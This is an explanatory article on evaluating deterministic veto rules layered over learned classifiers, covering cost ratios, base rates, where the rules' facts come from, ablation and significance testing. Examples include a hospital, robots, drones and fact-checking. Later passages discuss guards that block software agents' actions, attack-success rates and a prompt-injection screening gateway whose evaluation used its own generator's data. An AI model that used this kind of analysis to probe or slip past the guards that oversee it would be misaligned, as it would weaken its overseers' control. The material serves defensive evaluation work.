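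The correct calculation multiplies the classifier's miss rate by the rule's miss rate *among the unsafe cases that the classifier permitted*. The rule's rate is 25% for the first rule and 75% for the other, so the combined miss rates are 5% and 15%. The theorems of Shakarian and colleagues also measure a rule only on the cases that the classifier assigned to the class in question, so they do not need to assume independence.

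### Several rules

When two rules match the same case, the system withholds it only once. The benefit of a set of rules is therefore the number of unsafe positives that at least one rule stops, which may be far below the sum of the rules' separate benefits.

Suppose the hospital writes two more rules. Used alone after the classifier, the second rule would stop 12 unsafe and 18 safe cases. Its break-even ratio would be 1.5, slightly better than the first rule's. But the first rule already stops 9 of those 12 unsafe cases and 3 of the 18 safe ones. The third rule alone would stop 10 unsafe and 30 safe cases, but the first two already stop 9 of those unsafe cases and 5 of the safe ones.

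| Rule added | Extra unsafe cases stopped | Extra safe cases stopped | Break-even ratio of the addition | Accuracy | Total cost at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 93.5% | 445 |
| First | 15 | 25 | 1.7 | 92.5% | 170 |
| Second | 3 | 15 | 5 | 91.3% | 125 |
| Third | 1 | 25 | 25 | 88.9% | 130 |

The third rule alone would have cut the total cost from 445 to 275, but it raises the cost when added to the other two. If the hospital had written the rules in a different order, the final totals would be the same, but the change attributed to each rule would differ.

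Xi and colleagues prove that both *b* and *c* have diminishing returns: a rule never adds more to a large set of rules than it would to a smaller set within it. Overlap between rules therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of an extra rule. But the hospital's classifier permitted only 20 unsafe cases and 855 safe ones, so a growing list of rules runs out of unsafe cases to block long before it runs out of safe ones.

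A selection method can account for the overlap. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) learned rules that detect image classifiers' errors. At each step, their program adds the condition with the fewest new flags per newly caught error and discards any condition that would catch no new errors. It then compares the sets it has built and keeps the one that best balances errors caught against false alarms, which need not be the largest.

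*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that used rules to check a small language model's answers to algebra word problems and sent suspect ones to a stronger model. With one category of rules, the system caught 60% of the errors, and 76% of the answers it flagged were wrong. With three categories, it caught 75% of the errors, but only 49% of the answers it flagged were wrong, and the share of problems sent to the stronger model rose from 20% to 38%.

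Accuracy nevertheless rose from 86.0% to 87.7%. A veto could not have raised it with flags that were wrong more often than right, because a veto turns every false alarm into an error, whereas the stronger model can still answer a wrongly flagged problem correctly. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for systems that repair flagged answers. The gain is the share of answers that are wrong, times the share of those errors detected, times the share of detected errors repaired. The loss is the share of correct answers that the system flags and then makes wrong. In a test on molecular formulas, 22% of the answers were wrong at first, the detector found 82% of the errors, and the repair fixed 97% of those. With almost no correct answers made wrong, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%.

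### When unsafe cases are rare

Of the orders the classifier permitted, the hospital's rule stops 15 of the 20 unsafe ones and 25 of the 855 safe ones. If those rates stay the same while safe orders become more common, the rule stops the same number of unsafe orders but blocks more safe ones.

| All cases | Unsafe cases | Unsafe cases vetoed | Safe cases vetoed | Share of vetoes that are right | Break-even ratio |
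|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 25 | 37.5% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 275 | 5.2% | 18.3 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 15 | 2,775 | 0.5% | 185 |

At 20 to 1, the rule is clearly worth keeping in the first row, barely worth keeping in the second and harmful in the third. A team that measured the rule on a test set with 10% unsafe cases, and then used it where 0.1% are unsafe, could not tell from the two rates that it would be harmful there.

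A flag's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of flagging an unsafe case divided by the probability of flagging a safe one. For at least half of all flags to be right, this ratio must be at least 9 when 10% of cases are unsafe and at least 99 when 1% are (Pollanen, 2026, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*).

A rule's vetoes are less likely to be correct when it runs after a classifier, because the classifier has already removed most of the unsafe cases. In the 1,000-case example, 10% of all orders are unsafe, but only 2.3% of the permitted ones are. For half its vetoes to be correct, the rule would need a likelihood ratio of about 43, and it has about 26. If permitting an unsafe order is weighted 20 times as heavily as blocking a safe one, the rule needs a ratio of only about 2.1 to reduce the total weighted error.

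Pollanen does not accept such a low bar for the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. Pollanen compares them with a fixed standard, analogous to a legal standard of proof, that a flag should be right more often than not. In most places between 2% and 5% of defendants are rearrested for a violent crime before trial, and the tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. At a rearrest rate of 3%, about 84% of flags would be wrong even for a tool with a ratio of 6. This is a real objection to relying on a cost ratio alone, because a high enough cost ratio can justify any number of overblocks. When an overblock means jail for someone who would have harmed nobody, many people would reject that trade whatever the total cost.

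Low base rates cause the same trouble in ordinary software, such as tools that use a language model to find fabricated references in scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of references are fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags will be genuine references.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defense that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct, but this falls to 8.3% if only 0.1% are attacks. At that lower rate, the defense would have to interfere with only 0.1% of harmless interactions to get back to about 47%. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more concentrated. A rule's author can do this by narrowing the condition, for example to large transfers to a new payee, but the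 rule will then miss small ones.

### When the classifier improves

Suppose the hospital installs a new classifier that permits only 4 of the 100 unsafe orders instead of 20, and still withholds 45 safe ones. The rule stops 3 of those 4 and, as before, 25 safe orders. Its break-even ratio rises from 1.7 to 8.3, and at 20 to 1 it reduces the weighted error total by 35 instead of 275. If the new classifier has learned the pattern that the rule describes, *b* falls to zero and the rule only adds 25 overblocks.

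The number of overblocks can even grow. Suppose the rule also matches 10 safe orders that the old classifier already withheld by mistake, so the rule did no additional harm. If the new classifier correctly permits these orders, the rule will block them, and *c* will rise from 25 to 35 although the rule is unchanged. The hospital therefore has to count *b* and *c* again whenever it changes the classifier.

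In the robot experiments, the tolerable rate of false alarms was lower for robots that failed less often. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms an ideal monitor, one that recognized every failure at once, could raise before it became worse than no monitor. For a robot weakened with random disturbances, which failed 87 of 150 attempts, the limit was about 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded. For two undisturbed robots, which failed 14% and 11% of the time on a different set of tasks, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. The hand-written heuristic exceeded this limit, needlessly stopping about 7% of each undisturbed robot's successful attempts.

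## What information the rules read

The hospital's rule withholds drug B from any patient who takes drug A. To apply it, the program has to find out whether the patient takes A. If it misses that the patient takes A, even a correct rule will let the order through. How many unsafe and safe cases a rule stops therefore depends on where its facts come from.

A *recorded fact* comes from a database or instrument independent of the classifier, such as the pharmacy's list of dispensed drugs or, for a car, a radar return from an obstacle. An *extracted fact* comes from another learned model, such as a language model that reads the doctor's notes and lists the patient's drugs. A *self-reported fact* comes from the classifier that the rules check, such as its confidence or its explanation for permitting the order.

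Recorded facts can also be wrong. For instance, a patient's medication list may omit drug A because the patient bought it at another pharmacy. But unless the classifier relies on the same list, there is no particular reason for such omissions to occur in the orders that the classifier misjudges.

### How a misreading passes through a correct rule

Suppose the hospital has no dispensing record and uses a language model to read the notes. The note for the patient in the sample order contains only "continue home meds," and the letter that names A is an attachment.

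1. The language model reads the note and returns "current drugs: none."
2. The program stores this answer as the patient's drug list.
3. The rule looks for A in the list, doesn't find it, and does not match.
4. The classifier's verdict, "permit," stands.

Even when the rule is correct and the code works, the pharmacy still receives the dangerous order if the language model omits a drug that the patient is taking. The rule would block a safe order if the model instead listed a drug that the patient had stopped taking.

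The language model's misreadings do more harm the more they overlap with the classifier's own misses. Suppose a rule would match all 100 of the hospital's unsafe orders if it had the right facts, but the language model misreads 10 of them. If the misreadings are spread evenly, two fall among the 20 unsafe orders that the classifier permits, so two unsafe positives remain. If the same confusing notes also caused the classifier's errors, all 10 misreadings could fall among those 20 orders, leaving 10 unsafe positives.

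A rule that relies on facts reported by the classifier can repeat all of the classifier's errors. For example, if the classifier permitted 20 orders because it missed drug A in each, a rule that takes the drug list from the classifier will also miss A in all 20.

Rules that use extracted facts work well when the facts are easy to extract. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) generated 1,200 situations in which an agent had to apply the first matching rule from a list of four. JEV, a fast model that picks from a set of options, chose the right action 79.1% of the time when it had to read the history and apply the rules itself. When it only answered factual questions and ordinary code applied the rules to its answers, accuracy rose to 99.6%. Three other models reached between 96.5% and 100% this way. GPT-6.1, a slower reasoning model, made most of its errors by misreading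 the history. Adding its own factual answers to the history raised its accuracy only from 92.8% to 93.1%, because the answers contained the same misreadings.

Real documents are harder to read. On the tax cases in *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over legal and policy rules, models often picked the right rule but entered the wrong filing status or dependents.

*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses landing sites for drones. A neural network labels each region of a camera image as paved area, grass, water, person and so on. The system turns the labels into a graph that also records properties such as flatness and relations such as "near to." It then applies fixed rules to the graph to identify hazardous regions, without further use of a neural network. In 72 simulated scenarios, the system chose a point inside the safe zone 61 times, compared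 with 57 for the best of four other systems.

Most of the remaining failures came from wrong labels. In one scene, the network labeled the paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paved area. The rules then treated the pipes as pavement, and the assessment failed. The system also requires a region to pass the rules in several consecutive frames, which filters out intermittent labeling errors but not those that persist in every frame. Scattered errors were less of a problem. In another scene, the network mislabeled a few small patches as water, but the system still found a safe site because it also used each region's shape and surroundings.

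### Rules that read the model's own answers

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of rules that rely on facts reported by the model itself. In its fact-checking system, a language model reads evidence about a claim and returns a verdict. The model also reports whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, its confidence in that assessment, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. One rule accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the model assessed at least one passage the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a verdict fails a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information," in effect withholding it.

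One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model marked a passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule detected the contradiction. A rule that reads facts the model reports can detect this kind of inconsistency, but not a misreading that the model repeats throughout its reply.

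Across 293 claims, the rules withheld 24 verdicts, of which 14 were wrong and 10 were right. "Not enough information" was the correct answer for only 5 of the 14, so the number of correct final answers fell from 220 to 215. Seven of the 10 right verdicts were withheld because of a rule that triggers a second review by the model when a claim seems to report what someone said. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered this rule because the program treated "states" as a verb.

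Before adding the second review, Pavlíček and colleagues tested ten models on the same evidence. The rules' net effect ranged from a gain of 4 correct verdicts to a loss of 15. The model that lost 15 often labelled a claim "supported" while marking the evidence as not fully covering it, so the coverage rule alone replaced 15 of its verdicts. In the main test, which used a different model, that rule never changed a verdict. The benefit of a rule that reads self-reported facts therefore depends on how reliably the model fills in those fields, and switching models can change that benefit even if the new model's verdicts are no worse. The researchers had used all 293 claims during development, so the exact counts may not carry over to new claims.

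### CoreSense: one set of rules, several kinds of input

*CoreSense* (Zoe Li, 2026) describes a program of the same name that recommends whether a robot should go ahead with an action. The program stores records of past episodes, including failures, and retrieves the ones that match the current task. A retrieved record may be out of date, concern a different object or contradict the robot's sensors, so a set of deterministic rules, called the belief gate, checks the evidence before the program recommends anything. Tests of the program show how much the same rules can achieve with good facts and with poor ones.

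Each piece of evidence is a claim with a value, a source, a time, a scope (the task and object it applies to), a weight and a pointer to the original record. The gate makes four checks in order:

1. **Scope.** The claim has to concern the current task and object.
2. **Source.** A current observation from an authoritative source can settle an older disagreement, but a conclusion drawn by a model cannot override conflicting direct evidence.
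3. **Time.** The claim must not be stale.
4. **Contradiction and support.** No unresolved conflict may remain, and the evidence must be sufficient.

If the evidence passes, the gate returns "proceed." Otherwise it requests another observation, abstains or escalates the case. Li counts every outcome except "proceed" as withholding.

Li compared CoreSense with and without the gate, using the same retrieved records each time. The first test used 60 constructed cases based on a cable wiring and sorting job. The second used labels and descriptions from 80 recorded robot episodes, half of them normal. The third used video from 40 of those episodes, also half normal.

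| Input | Unsafe-positive rate | Overblocking rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cable cases | 20% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 83.3% → 100% |
| Labels and descriptions | 40% → 0% | 20% → 0% | 70% → 100% |
| Raw video | 20% → 0% | 70% → 100% | 55% → 50% |

In the second test, the gate removed both unsafe positives and overblocks. A pure veto layer could not have removed the overblocks, but this gate also worked as a release rule because it let current observations of a normal state override old records of failure.

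In that test, however, the gate received the dataset's own labels as observations. Li added a false claim that everything was normal to 20 of the 40 abnormal episodes, and the gate caught every conflict. This shows that the rules work as Li designed them when the facts are right, but not that a robot could obtain those facts.

For the video test, Amazon's Nova Lite model classified each episode as normal or abnormal from five frames per camera view. It was right about 12 of the 20 abnormal episodes and 10 of the 20 normal ones, little better than guessing. Without the gate, CoreSense permitted 4 abnormal and 6 normal episodes. The gate stopped all 10, so the scores were the same as those of a program that withholds every episode. By the (*b* − *c*)/*N* formula, accuracy changed by (4 − 6)/40, a loss of five percentage points.

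Li then tried a version that permitted an episode only if Nova Lite judged it normal from both camera views with a confidence of at least 0.8. The second view gave the program new images, but the same unreliable model interpreted them. This version permitted 14 episodes, 6 of them abnormal. The overblocking rate fell to 60%, but the unsafe-positive rate rose to 30%.

All confidence thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 led to the same decisions. Li also used 40 other episodes to find the lowest threshold that kept the unsafe-positive rate at or below 5%. This was 0.95, at which the system permitted nothing in either set. Li concludes that the model's self-reported confidence is not a useful basis for authorizing an action.

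Independent measurements gave better results for one hazard. Li trained a simple statistical model to estimate risk from motor currents, joint speeds and temperatures recorded on a different robot arm, the UR3. For protective stops, in which the arm halts itself for safety, the unsafe-positive rate was 0% and the overblocking rate was 36.1%. For lost grips, the rates were 16.7% and 69.7%. When the model used only the current in the gripping tool, it blocked every case for both hazards. An independent measurement helps only if the hazard affects it, and a dropped object may have little effect on the motor readings.

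These results come from different robots and tasks, so they do not measure how much telemetry would have improved the video test. Li tested the combination in a simulation with 300 faults and 200 safe cases, half of which had a blocked camera. With simulated signals for motion, load and contact, the system permitted all 200 safe cases and only 10 of the faults. A real gripper might not produce signals as clear as the ones Li invented.

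The evidence for CoreSense has other limits. One person designed both the rules and the tests, and no experiment involved controlling a live robot. The video test found no unsafe positives, but it included only 20 abnormal episodes, so the true rate could still be several percent.

### Checking an extracted fact against a catalog

A system can check an extracted fact against a recorded one. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, MEDIC, which Amazon Pharmacy tested in live operation. MEDIC turns a doctor's free-text direction into a standard one for the patient. A small language model first picks out the verb, dose, route and frequency from text such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily."

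Rules then compare these parts with a catalog of drugs. If the model extracts the verb "apply" but the catalog gives "take" because the drug is a tablet, MEDIC treats the mismatch as a sign of a misreading and makes no suggestion. Other rules block the suggestion if, for example, the frequency is missing or the model finds two values for the same part. A technician then writes the direction without a suggestion, so blocking a correct suggestion only adds some work.

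The rules stopped about 20% of MEDIC's suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions. Compared with MEDIC, a rival model trained on 1.5 million directions made 1.51 times as many errors that a pharmacist would have had to send back, but only 0.58 times as many in the cases where MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC's overall advantage came from making no suggestion in the difficult cases. The rival model produced directions for those too, with misleadingly high confidence, so a rule based on that confidence would have been a poor substitute for the catalog.

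In live use, errors that pharmacists caught and sent back fell by 33% with MEDIC compared with the system it replaced. This comparison covers the whole of MEDIC, so it does not isolate the effect of the rules.

The catalog covers about 99% of the pharmacy's drugs, but it may contain only some parts of the direction for each. For methotrexate, misreading "once weekly" as "once daily" can kill the patient. If the model makes this mistake and the catalog has no frequency for methotrexate, none of the rules will stop the suggestion, and a person will have to notice the error.

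### How independent the facts need to be

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot's safety layer should be independent of the model it monitors. The two should share no parameters or training objectives, and as little training data as possible. The safety layer should also get its information through separate channels, such as extra sensors. Otherwise, whatever misleads the model may mislead the safety layer at the same time. The idea predates learned models. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that traditional safety monitors check their rules against redundant sources of observation.

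Using another language model as the source provides much less independence than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models agreed more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models estimating quantities tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with error correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families, so switching to another family may not help much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to ensure when the safety layer uses such models.

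Components that share hardware can also fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors and planners may share sensors or clocks, and calls on researchers to state their assumptions about independence.

Kim and colleagues' standard is hard to meet in practice because independent data are often missing or expensive. Amazon had to combine two public databases with its own, update the combined database daily and pay experts to maintain its own part. In the CoreSense tests, telemetry was a poor indicator of whether the robot had lost its grip.

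A safety layer that reads only independent facts can also be too cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose safety layer detects obstacles from laser range measurements, using a method with proven limits. On its own, the layer cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for objects in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the lane boundaries found by the learned driving system.

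It is provably acceptable for the safety layer to use the lane detector's output if the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. If only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still prevents the collision, but the risk is higher when both detectors fail. In an example with invented values, a lane error causes an accident directly with probability *f*₁ = 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes with probability *f*₂ = 0.5, and the lane error misleads the safety layer with probability *f*₃ = 0.4.

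| Design | Risk when both detectors fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer with laser data only | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Safety layer that also uses learned lane boundaries | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) | 36% |
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) | 60% |

Bansal and colleagues do not let the safety layer use anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on. If preprocessing removes a pedestrian from the sensor data, for example, a safety layer that reads the same processed data will miss the pedestrian too.

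Their definition of independence is weaker than the one Kim and colleagues propose. In the simulated car, a single neural network produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections. Neither output feeds into the other, but a fault in the part of the network they share could corrupt both, and the proof does not cover that case.

When no independent source exists, a designer can at least make the rule account for uncertainty. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception model returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a probability the designer chooses. The rule permits an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. In the hospital example, the rule would withhold an order for B whenever the notes did not make clear whether the patient takes A. The number of overblocks then depends on how often the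 model can narrow the set. A model that did little better than guessing, as Nova Lite did on the robot videos, would have to return "normal or abnormal" for most episodes, and the rule would withhold all of those.

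## Measuring the trade-off by ablation

An *ablation* is a test that a team runs twice, once with a component in place and once with it removed or altered. For a layer of veto rules, the team counts the unsafe cases (*b*) and safe cases (*c*) that only the rules stopped. Counting these cases is easy, but it is harder to confirm that the rules caused the difference and that a simpler change would not have done as well.

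### The same cases and the same verdicts

The classifier should judge each case only once. The team saves the verdicts and applies the rules to a copy, so that any difference between the two sets of results comes from the rules. If the team ran a language model a second time instead, some verdicts might change for other reasons. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware and on the other requests it is processing, even at a setting that should remove all randomness. They cite accuracy differences of up to 9% for models that reason before they answer.

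Li followed this protocol with CoreSense, the program that checks evidence before a robot acts. Li also ran each experiment three times and confirmed that the decision files were byte-identical.

Saved verdicts also make it easy to test a stricter rule. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard grades a software agent's proposed actions and normally blocks only those at level 4. The researchers rescored its saved grades as if it had blocked everything from level 2 upward. For the initial guard, the share of successful attacks fell from 19.6% to 3.2% on one set of tests, while the share of harmless tasks it blocked rose from 3.6% to 14.6%. An attack still counted as successful if the agent had carried out the violation before the first block.

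Rescoring works only if the rules do not affect what happens next. A blocked agent may try something else, and the saved record does not contain that attempt. In such a system, the team has to run everything again.

The results should include *b*, *c*, accuracy and both error rates, with and without the rules. They should also state whether a referral counts as withheld. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports that evaluations of one kind of defense rarely state this convention.

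A single error rate can make bad rules look good. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati added two deny lists to the same learned access-control system. One list contained every entry that an author had written from the policy's text, and the other contained only the entries that had passed a check against the whole policy. On the E-Document policy, the unchecked list cut the unsafe-positive rate from 30% to 8% but refused 54% of the requests that the policy grants. On the Workforce policy, it refused 58% of the requests that policy grants, and its unsafe-positive rate was 15.8%, only slightly below the checked list's 16.4%. The checked list added no wrongful refusals on either policy, yet a comparison of unsafe positives alone would favor the unchecked list on both.

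### Could the difference be luck?

In a small test, the rules may do well by chance. The *exact McNemar test* estimates how easily that could happen. It excludes cases where the versions with and without rules agree, because they favor neither. Each remaining case is a *fix*, where only the version with rules is right, or a *break*, where only the version without rules is right. If the rules made no difference to accuracy, fixes and breaks would be equally likely.

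In Li's test on constructed cable-wiring cases, the rules changed ten decisions, and all ten were fixes. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row once in 1,024 attempts. The usual form of the test also counts the opposite extreme, ten breaks, so the probability is

2 / 1,024 = 0.00195

or about 0.002. This number is called the *p-value*, and by convention researchers treat a result below 0.05 as unlikely to be luck.

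Li's video test also had ten changed decisions, but four were fixes and six were breaks. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 75% of the time (calculated from the published counts), so the test gives no reason to think the rules raised or lowered accuracy.

Most real results contain some breaks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. Accuracy rises by 7/20, or 35 percentage points, and the p-value is 0.039. The other 11 cases don't affect the p-value. With fewer than six changed decisions, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 even if every change is a fix, so a rule that rarely changes anything needs a large test set.

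Both versions judged the same cases, so their accuracy scores rise and fall together. Computing the uncertainty of each score separately before comparing them is a common mistake that overstates the uncertainty of the difference. Kübler and colleagues estimate that it is overstated by a factor of about 2.2 in typical comparisons of a language model with a compressed copy of itself. With the paired test, they could detect a loss of accuracy as small as 0.3%.

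The test also has an approximate version, and when the p-value is near 0.05, the choice of version can change whether a difference counts as significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares two language models whose scores differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. Kotawala calculates that a reliable test of such a small gap would need about twice as many questions.

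The McNemar test gives fixes and breaks equal weight, which is often wrong for a safety rule. The hospital's rule stopped 15 unsafe orders (three quarters of the unsafe positives) and 25 safe ones. The p-value for that split is 0.15, which could be misread as showing that the rule does nothing.

It is more useful to calculate how often the vetoes are right. In the test, 15 of 40 were right, or 37.5%, with a *95% Wilson interval* of 24% to 53%. A Wilson interval is a range of true rates compatible with the count, designed so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. The hospital decided that one unsafe positive is as bad as 20 overblocks, so its rule reduces the weighted error total if more than 4.8% of its vetoes are right. The whole interval lies above 4.8%, so the test is large enough to show that the rule reduces this total for orders like those tested. But the interval also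 includes 50%, so the test doesn't show whether the rule raises or lowers accuracy.

### What a count of zero can show

With the rules on, CoreSense permitted none of the 20 abnormal episodes in the video test. The most common formula for error bars would give 0% with no uncertainty, because it calculates uncertainty from the observed rate and the result is zero when that rate is zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this problem in a 20-question test of language models. They also simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, they recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian method.

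When a system makes no errors on *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84).

| Unsafe cases tested | Unsafe cases permitted | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 16% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.4% |

Only unsafe cases count toward *n*. A test with 10,000 cases, 20 of them unsafe, gives no better estimate of the unsafe-positive rate than a test with those 20 alone.

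Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how large a test has to be. A system that fails 1% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 independent cases, so a clean result on 299 cases is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 cases, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

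Some zeros follow from the code and need no statistics. For example, a working deny list permits none of the requests it covers. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore label each zero in their results as either "by construction" or "observed." The distinction matters when a team reports a single overall unsafe-positive rate. If its rules cover 280 of 300 unsafe test cases by definition, a total of zero unsafe positives is evidence about only the other 20.

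The same caution applies to small counts above zero. In a simulation of robot faults, one version of Li's system permitted 14 of 300 cases, or 4.7%, just under the 5% limit Li had set. The confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 7.7%, so the true rate may well be over the limit.

### The classifier alone with a stricter threshold

A veto layer makes the system stricter, so it permits fewer unsafe cases almost regardless of what the rules contain. To test whether the rules are good, a team has to compare them with the simplest way to make the system equally strict, which is moving the classifier's threshold.

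With the rule on, the hospital's system withholds 70 safe orders and permits 5 unsafe ones. The hospital should switch the rule off and lower the threshold until the classifier alone withholds 70 safe orders. If the classifier then permits 12 unsafe orders, the rule is clearly better than the stricter threshold. If it permits only 4, the hospital could drop the rule and permit one fewer unsafe order.

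A rule can work better than the threshold when the classifier gives an unsafe case a very low score. The order for drug B scored only 0.04. A threshold low enough to stop it would also stop every safe order that scored higher, while the rule stops only orders that combine A and B.

Some rules fail the comparison. Guo (2026), in *RAEGL*, studied whether to apply a correction to a statistical forecast, a decision that resembles permitting a case. In 720 simulated decisions, always applying the selected correction made the forecasts worse 42.1% of the time. A set of checks, including a required minimum improvement on separate data, reduced this to 18.5%. But requiring only the minimum improvement also reduced it to 18.5%, and led to the same decision in 718 of the 720 cases. In the other two, the additional checks rejected corrections that would have helped.

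The fall from 42.1% to 18.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of it came from applying fewer corrections, which any strict threshold would achieve. The checks roughly halved the number of corrections applied. Among those still applied, 37.6% did harm, compared with 42.6% without any checks.

An ablation should also use the classifier's best settings. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested rules that a program had extracted from access data and that answered some requests in place of a learned model. With one configuration of the model, the rules permitted fewer unsafe requests and refused fewer legitimate ones than the model did. When the researchers tuned the model's threshold on separate data, the rules still refused fewer legitimate requests but permitted about three percentage points more of the unsafe ones. The rules did better on both kinds of error in only one of four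 configurations.

The ranking of two guards can also change with the blocking level. At the normal level in *AgentPolicyForge*, one trained guard let 8.2% of attacks succeed and another 10.8%, but the first also blocked more harmless tasks. When both guards blocked from level 2, they blocked the same share of harmless tasks on that set of tests, and the second guard missed one fewer attack than the first.

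*GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on manipulated rankings in AI search, combines a keyword filter with a language model that scores texts. The keyword filter has no threshold, so the researchers adjusted the model's threshold until the two together flagged the intended share of unaltered texts. This leaves little room to adjust the threshold if the keywords alone cause many false alarms. On one dataset, the keywords flagged 20% of the unaltered texts.

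The team should choose the threshold on cases that resemble those in the final test but are not used in it. *GEO-Bench* chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of unaltered texts on four datasets, then applied it to a fifth dataset. The actual rate averaged 10.4% and was 43% on one dataset. If the hospital's stricter threshold blocked far more than 7.8% of safe orders in the final test, the comparison would be unfair to the classifier.

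### Credit for a single rule

Ablating the whole layer does not show which rules produced the result. Suppose two veto rules stop the same ten unsafe orders and nothing else. Three common methods of measuring each rule's contribution would each give a different answer.

| Method | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one rule and keep the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use each rule alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
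| Average over the orders of adding them | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Removing either rule changes nothing, because the other still stops all ten orders. Adding either rule alone stops all ten. Under the third method, the rule added first gets credit for ten orders and the other gets none, so each averages five. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. Only this method's credits add up to the ten orders that the rules stop.

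Ten rules can be added in more than 3.6 million sequences, but with veto rules the hospital doesn't have to try every sequence. A rule's average contribution over all sequences always equals its share when each stopped case is divided equally among the rules that match it. If three rules match an unsafe order that the classifier permitted, each gets a third of a point. The hospital can divide overblocked safe orders the same way. Both calculations require the program to test every rule on every case, because stopping at the first match would assign the whole case to that rule.

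Someone deciding whether to delete a rule needs the removal figure, and has to recalculate it after every deletion. If the hospital deleted both rules at once because each had a removal figure of zero, ten unsafe orders would reach the pharmacy. A rule with a removal figure of zero can still be useful. If one rule reads the pharmacy's dispensing record and the other reads the doctor's notes, each can serve as a backup when the other's data is missing.

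### Cases that the rule authors have not seen

People who write rules while looking at a list of errors will write rules that catch those errors. A fair test must therefore use cases they did not see before finishing the rules, as in a blind test of an agent that pays invoices.

BARBICAN, a security gateway, shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. It sits between a language-model agent and its tools and screens for *prompt injection*, text that tries to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), whose group built the gateway, ablated it in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*. Their main test has 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The group's own generator produced 20,519 of these prompts, and five of BARBICAN's hand-written rules target patterns from that generator.

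| | Main test | Independent records |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-positive rate | 19% | 69% |
| Overblocking rate | 4% | 18% |

The independent records were 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless texts that were not in the main test, although they came from the same public collections as 4,481 of its prompts. The table compares results for the whole gateway, so the five rules may explain only part of the gap. In the main test, however, switching off the rules let through another 937 attacks.

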